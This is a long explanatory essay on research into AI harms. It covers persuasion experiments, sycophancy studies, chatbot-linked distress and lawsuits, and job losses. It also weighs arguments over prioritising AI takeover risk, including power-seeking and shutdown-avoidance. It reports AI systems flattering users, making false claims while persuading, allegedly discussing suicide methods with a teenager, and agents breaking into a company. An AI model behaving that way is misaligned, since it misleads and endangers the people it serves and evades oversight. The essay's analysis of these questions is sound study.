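The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to pick the draft reply it predicted would shift the user's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a government could do the same without an AI company's permission.

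Giving the models personal information about participants made little difference to how persuasive they were. This was a weak test of Harris's fear of software that learns each person's weaknesses, because the models had at most a participant's opinions and a few demographic details, not years of viewing history. Models told to appeal to moral values did worse than models simply told to be persuasive. The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims per conversation.

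Many of those claims were false, although 81% were accurate overall, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. Its conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. This amounts to six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

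The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate and about equally persuasive. A developer could probably remove many of the errors without making a model much less convincing, but someone who cares only about winning has no reason to do so.

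### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It also shifted opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

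AI won largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. All the conversations were in text, so a champion might do better when speaking.

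People could not tell which persuaders to distrust. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These effects fade but do not vanish. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. One conversation with a chatbot can therefore change political opinions, and a small part of the change can last for months. It is still conjecture that these lasting effects add up over many conversations, but the question is important for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

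*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a model's score in an opinion experiment is weak evidence of how many people it could get to act. In the contest with the canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on how participants responded to a new request for a donation.

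Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that discussing a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 reduced believers' confidence in it by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this research alongside newer work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Because chatbots can persuade people of both true and false claims, their effect on belief depends heavily on who writes their instructions.

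### Propagandists still need an audience

The participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics with a stranger, but a propagandist has to find people who will do it for nothing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. In August the company banned a group of accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

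Hackenburg and colleagues note that some covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. But they also point out that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade each reader. Finding readers can therefore matter more to a propagandist than having the best arguments.

Covert influence campaigns are known to use AI, but the claim that this has changed the result of an election is conjecture. Discovering a campaign does not show that anyone believed it. OpenAI can also describe only the campaigns it catches, and a careful operator could avoid its detection by running a model on their own computers.

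### Does flattery make people more extreme?

When people ask chatbots for advice, *sycophancy* (flattery or undue agreement) is a more common problem than propaganda. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

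That comparison is a little unfair to the models. The researchers chose only posts that the Reddit forum had condemned, so the human approval rate was zero by design, and any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would look like a flatterer. Even so, a model that sides with the writer in half of these cases is not much use as a critic.

In the most realistic experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, it made no difference whether people thought the advice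 came from a human or an AI. The paper suggests that sycophantic replies may have their effect because they less often mentioned the other person and how things might look to them.

Flattery can mislead even without a false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who weighs evidence correctly but does not know that the AI picks examples to suit them. By Bayes's rule, the person's belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing examples *d*₁ to *d*ₙ is

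*p*(*h* | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) ∝ *p*(*h*) × *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × … × *p*(*dₙ* | *h*).

Suppose someone is trying to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers. They guess that it allows only even numbers that rise by two, such as 2, 4, 6, but think it equally likely that it allows any rising numbers. Suppose the broader rule is true, and only one in ten random examples of it would fit the guess. If an AI offers 8, 10, 12 because it fits the guess, a person who thinks the example was random will become 91% sure of the narrow rule. A second such example will make them 99% sure. Both examples follow the true rule, but they have made the person nearly certain of a false one. A random example would have had a 90% chance of refuting the guess.

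*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that chatting with a sycophantic AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some chatted with an AI and others did not. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap narrowed at least marginally significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in only one. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked in advance, 82% had predicted that AI would drive the two sides apart.

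Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn facts from the AI and allow for its flattery, just as a diner can learn from a friend's restaurant scores if the diner knows the friend always adds two points. In tasks with a correct answer, AI advice made people more accurate. When the researchers instructed the AI to flatter more, it brought the two sides together less, which fits this explanation if people did not expect that much flattery. Even then, the two sides ended up no further apart than they did without AI.

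The two findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that did not flatter, so their result shows that less flattery would be better, but not that consulting a flattering chatbot about a quarrel leaves a person worse off than brooding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann included people who had no AI, but their participants were mostly making economic choices, where they had less pride at stake than in a quarrel with a friend. A test of real quarrels that included a group without a chatbot would help settle whether the comparison group or the type of decision matters more.

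The experimental results conflict more directly on what users want. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, and warned that companies would have little reason to fix the sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also saw no trend toward more flattery among 102 other models. Perhaps people like some agreement but find a lot of it tiresome, in which case the market would keep chatbots sycophantic without making them steadily more so.

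### Does a chatbot replace friends?

Bakker worries that machines will weaken the signals people use to recognise someone who cares. The nearest thing to a test of this is a three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group with no AI.

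People who used the sycophantic AI came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with an average gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral AI. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale versus 5.70 for the neutral group. This effect is small, since the average user of the sycophantic AI would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Users of the sycophantic AI did not spend less time with other people.

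People may need more than three weeks to drift away from their friends, or they may never do so. Satisfaction was also one of several exploratory measures, which makes a chance finding more likely. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the sycophantic AI turned users against the people they had quarrelled with. After one conversation, its users blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral AI did, and were just as able to take that person's perspective. This is some evidence against the idea that flattery works by making users less able to see the other side.

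The best-known trial on loneliness comes from MIT and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Voice seemed to have some advantages over text, but these faded among heavy users.

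The result that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial used random assignment, participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so this link is only a correlation. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might seek out the chatbot, or a bad month might cause both. All the participants had a chatbot, so the trial also provides no estimate of how lonely they would have been without one.

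### How many users are in trouble?

Trials with a thousand people are too small to study rare disasters, so researchers look for signs of them in AI companies' records. Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower users, for instance by distorting their picture of reality. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. In about one in 300 of the conversations studied, the user showed signs of being severely vulnerable.

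The average combines subjects with very different rates. About 40% of the conversations were on technical matters such as software development, where the risk was minimal. If none of the cases came from those conversations, the rate among the rest would be about one in 790. The figures are for the *potential* to distort, and the study found signs of actual harm less often. They also count conversations rather than people, so one person in a crisis could account for dozens.

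In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. Conlon and Schwardmann note that it has since reached a billion weekly users. At the same rate, 1.5 million of them would have such conversations each week.

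These numbers are alarming, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Suppose that 0.15% of all adults are planning suicide in any week, and that chatbots have no influence on them. If those people use ChatGPT as often as everyone else and tell it about their plans, OpenAI will find the same rate among its users. If they use it more than others do, perhaps because it is available at three in the morning, the rate will be higher, even if the conversations help them.

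A rate like this also doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless. If ChatGPT made things worse for only one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people, it would harm 1,200 people in a week, and the overall rate would barely change. A company could measure the effect by releasing a safer version to a random half of its users first and comparing how often people in each half later show signs of a crisis. Only OpenAI and its competitors have the data for such a comparison.

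Courts rule on individual cases, and can sometimes read every message a person exchanged with a chatbot. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of its characters. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death.

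A transcript showing that a chatbot said something terrible to a child in danger is reason enough to change the product. But neither transcripts nor settlements establish what the child would have done without the chatbot. Experiments on how flattery affects people make it very plausible that chatbots seriously harm some vulnerable users, but the claim that they have raised the overall rate of psychosis or suicide is so far conjecture.

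### The missing office jobs

AI may be reducing white-collar employment, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in November 2026 than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

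Most of the "missing" people never lost a job, so the estimate depends on how many jobs there should have been. For example, an industry with 30 million workers in 2019 would have about 32.2 million seven years later if it grew by 1% a year, but about 31.1 million if it grew by 0.5%. Changing the assumed trend by half a percentage point therefore changes the estimate by more than a million jobs. The fall of 700,000 is more certain because it compares two counts.

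That fall has other plausible causes. Companies hired more office workers during the pandemic than they turned out to need. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a February summary, lists the correction of this overhiring and ordinary streamlining alongside automation. It dates the start of the losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022. ChatGPT appeared in November of that year, when few companies could have reorganised around it, so the first losses almost certainly had another cause. AI may have caused later losses, but a chart of total employment would look much the same whether or not it did.

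Researchers try to isolate AI's part by comparing jobs where people use it a lot with jobs where they don't. The results conflict:

- In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment, as the economist J.C. Punongbayan recounts in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).
- In August, a Stanford study of payroll records found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, largely because of weaker hiring. Its authors called their findings descriptive, not causal.
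- Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, however, was 6.7% lower after 2023, and the lowest-paid workers lost most.

The Yale and Stanford results could both be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a hiring freeze could hurt them badly while hardly affecting total employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude, which is better than guessing which jobs AI could do. But their method assumes that without AI, pay in exposed and unexposed occupations would have changed in the same way. There is good reason to doubt that, because the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit office workers hardest and many exposed jobs are in offices.

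### Call centres in Manila and elsewhere

AI's effect on jobs should be clearer in call centres, because chatbots can answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October, put the world's call-centre workforce 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. It had shrunk, year on year, in each of the last eight quarters and in none of the 62 before that. Those 62 quarters go back to 2009 and include the pandemic recession, so an ordinary slump does not explain the decline very well. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, and then fell behind it. This comparison is stronger evidence of AI's effect than the American totals are, because a general fall in office hiring would have affected call centres and other office work alike.

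Growth in the Philippines suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. Contact centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. Rogelberg likewise reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call centres are still growing. Companies may be replacing some expensive workers with chatbots and moving other calls to cheaper countries, which would fit Revelio's finding that the decline began in rich countries.

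AI could also have helped Filipino workers. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved most. If each worker handles 15% more calls, a company needs about 13% fewer workers for the same number of calls. It will keep all its staff only if lower prices or better service bring in 15% more business. It is unclear from the Philippine figures which of these happened, because employment might have grown faster without AI. Proposals in Washington to bring call-centre work back to the United States could also slow hiring, independently of AI.

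Call-centre workers who lose their jobs usually end up in worse ones. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those in middle-income countries who moved to another job went into technical support, software or similar fields, where the typical move raised pay by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, mostly for less pay.

Punongbayan is more worried about people who have not started yet. Recruits have always learned the trade on simple calls, which companies automate first. He wants employers to pay for apprenticeships to replace that training. But an employer that trains a recruit may lose them to a competitor that did not, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

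## Why do some writers put post-Singularity scenarios first?

Someone can accept all this evidence about students, chatbot users and office workers and still want the next million dollars to go to preventing an AI takeover, mainly because of the number of lives at stake. Writers who take this view usually add that extinction would be permanent, whereas superintelligence could repair most of the earlier harms if it goes well.

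### Counting everyone who might ever live

The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would cut off a history that might run for another billion years.

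Bostrom estimated how many people that history might contain. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average. He considered 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out people in space and minds that run on computers. When he included them, his estimate rose to at least 10⁵² lives.

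He concluded that anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should follow a rule of thumb he called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He did not think the rule was absolute, since there are other moral ends.

The arithmetic assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. Bostrom stated both assumptions explicitly. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never being born will reject the second. Bostrom offered such readers other reasons to prevent extinction, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's view that humanity's future is a vast shared project that people owe some loyalty. On that view extinction is very bad, but the view doesn't measure how bad, so it can't show that reducing the risk by one chance in 100 million outweighs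 saving a million people today.

### Counting only people alive now

The case for putting extinction first can also do without future people. Suppose a programme against present harms would prevent *H* = 100,000 deaths a year until an intelligence explosion *T* years from now. After that it makes no difference, because either AI does the same work better or everyone is dead. For the same money, a rival programme would lower the chance that the explosion kills all *N* = 8 billion people by an amount *D*. The first saves *HT* lives and the second saves *DN* lives on average, so they are equal when

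*D* = *HT* / *N*.

If the explosion is three years away, the first programme saves 300,000 people, and the second must lower the risk by about 1 in 27,000 to match it. If the explosion is 30 years away, the first saves three million, so the second must lower the risk by ten times as much. This is why people who expect the Singularity soon tend to favour work on controlling it.

| Years until the explosion | *D* needed, counting people alive now | *D* needed, counting 10¹⁶ lives |
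|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 33 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 3.3 billion |

In the last column, the date no longer matters much. To catch up at the old values of *D*, the first programme would have to prevent 125 billion deaths a year, more than fifteen times the number of people alive.

Sums like this soon give absurd results. If there is only a 1% chance that Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives is right, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 10⁴⁰ would be worth more than saving everyone on Earth, even though the change would be too small for anyone to detect. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, say that the argument "overshoots". A government that followed it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like self-sustaining underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

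They prefer cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety. They estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. They propose precautions against all three that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. If these precautions lowered the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives would be worth $646 billion, even at a low value of $7 million each and with a steep discount for benefits that come later.

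The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At the usual American value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. His main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve only half of that reduction. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

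These results show that AI safety is a better use of money than ordinary consumption, such as a new television, but not that it is better than other ways of saving lives. If Shulman and Thornley are right, their $400 billion of precautions would save at least five million people worldwide, at up to $80,000 each. A programme against present harms that saved lives for $10,000 each would do far more good with the same money. But at most $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI safety and governance, and by their method that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 65,000.

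### How the date affects the sum

People used to dismiss this kind of work because superintelligence was so far away. They often compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that the situation is more like moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The paper adds that a solution might take longer to find than superintelligence takes to build. In the invented example, a distant date makes the second programme harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

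Nobody knows *T*, though, and in a July interview with Wiblin (2026), the existential risk researcher Toby Ord described 14 mistakes people make about such dates. Suppose *T* is equally likely to be three years or 30. The first programme then saves 1.65 million people on average, and the second must lower the risk by about 1 in 4,800 to match it. Someone who is fairly sure of a short wait should still give a lot of weight to the chance of a long one, because the first programme would save so many more people if the wait were long.

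A short wait may also leave less time to lower the risk. If every year of the second programme lowers it by the same amount, *T* cancels out of the comparison. The programmes are then equal when the second lowers the risk by *H*/*N*, or 1 in 80,000, each year, whether the explosion is three years away or 30. So an early date favours work on control only if that work can achieve most of its benefit quickly. In Jones's model, which assumes something in between, a risk five years away justifies spending 16.9% of GDP a year and one 20 years away justifies 10.2%, but the more distant risk justifies more spending in total.

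### Nobody knows *D*

Every value of *D* is a judgement, because nobody can test for human extinction the way a health programme can compare towns that received help with towns that didn't. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what people know about this one. They claim that their precautions would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they consider "a low bar". It may be, but the figure covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, and it is hard to say how much of it is due to AI.

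Even the sign of *D* is uncertain. Research that makes AI easier to control might also make it more useful, and so bring the explosion closer. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by only 1 in 500,000, far too little to match the first programme over three years. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone choosing between grants, and a bigger estimate of the total danger does not remove it.

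### A reason to hurry?

Counting only people alive now can also favour building superintelligence sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared launching it at once with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy as long as

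(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. When he allowed for safety work that gradually lowers the risk, the best delay was usually a few years at most. He suggested moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and we count only people alive today, delaying it by a year saves lives overall only if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If 10¹⁶ future lives are also at stake, lowering the risk by about one in 160 million is enough. So people who agree that superintelligence matters most can still disagree about whether to slow it down.

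The answer also depends on how much risk people will accept for a gain. In slides from November, Jones (2025) considered AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about how people value extra income, society should accept a risk of up to 33%. If people value further income gains less, the limit falls to 2% or below, but it rises back to about 25% if AI also halves the death rate.

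In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong feared that people would use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to support acceleration, although the reader thought it worked by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but he thought it worth finding out what that view implies.

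### Can the other problems wait?

Some writers put post-Singularity scenarios first because they expect superintelligence either to solve our other problems or to cause a catastrophe that makes them irrelevant. If it goes well, AI can cure diseases, support people who lost their jobs and teach algebra to adults who never learned it. These writers therefore count the harm from such problems only up to the intelligence explosion. People who accept this deferral argument conclude that they should work on controlling AI now and leave the rest until later.

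In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept the argument for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, then searching for drugs by hand today mostly helps patients in the meantime. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably arrive late, when AI can help with the preparation.

They reject leaving a problem to future AI if the problem would arrive before the AI that could solve it. For example, AI might damage a society's ability to reason together before anyone has AI that can help govern that society. A small group might also use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

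Some opportunities also disappear before superintelligence arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones armies build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so people who want to influence treaties or who is in charge may have to start early. Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one country has superintelligence, it has no reason to share.

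MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore support preparing for much more than loss of control, including some harms that have already begun. They worry about public reasoning, partly because of persuasive chatbots. They also point out that people who stay in charge during an intelligence explosion will rely on what they already know, because they may not learn fast enough. This is a reason to care now about lost skills, and a stronger one if early work changes how the explosion turns out.

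Deferral works best for harms that someone can put right later. A good AI tutor could teach algebra to a 30-year-old, but it couldn't give back the career that person might have had, and it could do nothing for someone who had already died. Bostrom similarly argues that delay harms the old and the sick most, because they are the least likely to live until superintelligence can help them. In the invented example, superintelligence could not have brought back any of the people whose lives the first programme saves before the explosion.

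Repair also requires somebody to share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an explosion could leave huge gains in wealth in a few hands. Suppose it comes in three years, but the owners of the new wealth do little for everyone else, and the first programme goes on preventing 100,000 deaths a year for another 27 years. To match it, the second programme must lower the risk by 1 in 2,700, just as if the explosion were 30 years away.

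### Irreversibility and neglect

People can correct most mistakes after they see the damage, but nobody would be left to correct extinction. Bostrom thought this mattered especially because people may be badly wrong about what a good future looks like. If so, the best they can do is keep their options open and try to become wiser. This is a good reason to avoid extinction even for someone who distrusts his estimate of 10¹⁶ lives.

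Irreversibility does not justify adding anything to the sum for people alive now, because *D* × *N* already counts their deaths as permanent. The 100,000 deaths a year that the first programme prevents are permanent too. Irreversibility adds weight only for someone who also cares about what humanity could have become.

Neglect matters because the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most. Suppose AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, and each billion dollars of research halves it. The first billion lowers the risk by one percentage point, the second by half a point and the third by a quarter. Jones concluded that people are very likely spending too little on reducing the risk, even from a selfish point of view. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used his work to make that case to people who don't share the forum's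 concern for the distant future.

The field is less neglected than it was. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls the level of concern about existential risks from AI unprecedented. He points to the British government's 2023 summit on these risks, a California bill against them that passed the legislature, and more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on them. This level of concern could still be too low for the size of the danger. But a donor needs to know what the next project would achieve, which neither Jones's percentages nor Thorstad's examples can show.

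### How small a chance deserves attention?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people should take the danger seriously without waiting for agreement on any of these numbers. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

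Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks AI that could wipe out the species should meet a much stricter standard, perhaps that of airliners, which have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

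Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger have more to prove than people who worry about it, because a wrong dismissal would do so much more harm. Criminal courts similarly make the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price admits that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, but points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either. Bostrom compares such a situation to a cave that might contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it isn't safe for someone who can't tell whether a lion is inside.

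An obvious objection is *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward so large that the expected value favors handing over the wallet. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord, for example, put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century.

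That reply only partly succeeds, because a donor has to look at *D*, which can be tiny even when the danger is large. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, the average researcher lowers it by one in a million. Counting only people alive now, that saves 8,000 lives on average, so it isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. But a grant that lowers the risk by one chance in a trillion looks good only if the donor counts vast numbers of future people, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

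Price also doesn't try to show that AI takeover should come *first*. He asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and suggests that studying them together would waste less effort. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics pass his test too. People can use the principle to identify which dangers they can't ignore, but not to decide how to divide a budget among them.

### Would superintelligence seek power?

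The size of the danger depends partly on whether AI would try to take power. Thorstad examined the leading argument that it would, which comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to give these agents the right goals than to build ones that merely look good enough to use.
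4. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth steps usually depend on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will all want power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad divides this idea into three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first is easy to defend, but Carlsmith's argument needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

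Supporters of the argument point to AI systems that learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that such systems are very simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

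A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on far more capable models, which could surely have explained why breaking into another company is wrong. Their attack was closer to robbing the bank than to taking over the world, so it weakens Thorstad's reassurance but doesn't establish the third claim.

Another argument is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that in certain simple models most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this counts all possible goals, not just the ones that training is likely to produce. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't show he could easily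 have become a robber. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it is less reassuring about real AI because it assumes that training shapes a machine's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's.

Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs a strong argument, and that doubts about it make work on present harms, poverty or climate change more attractive. Price would put the burden of proof on those who doubt the claim. Price is right that a danger this large deserves investigation even if it is unproven, but anyone dividing up a budget also has to ask how probable it is. Disaster could also come by other routes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of people seizing power with AI's help to come before the danger of AI seizing it alone.

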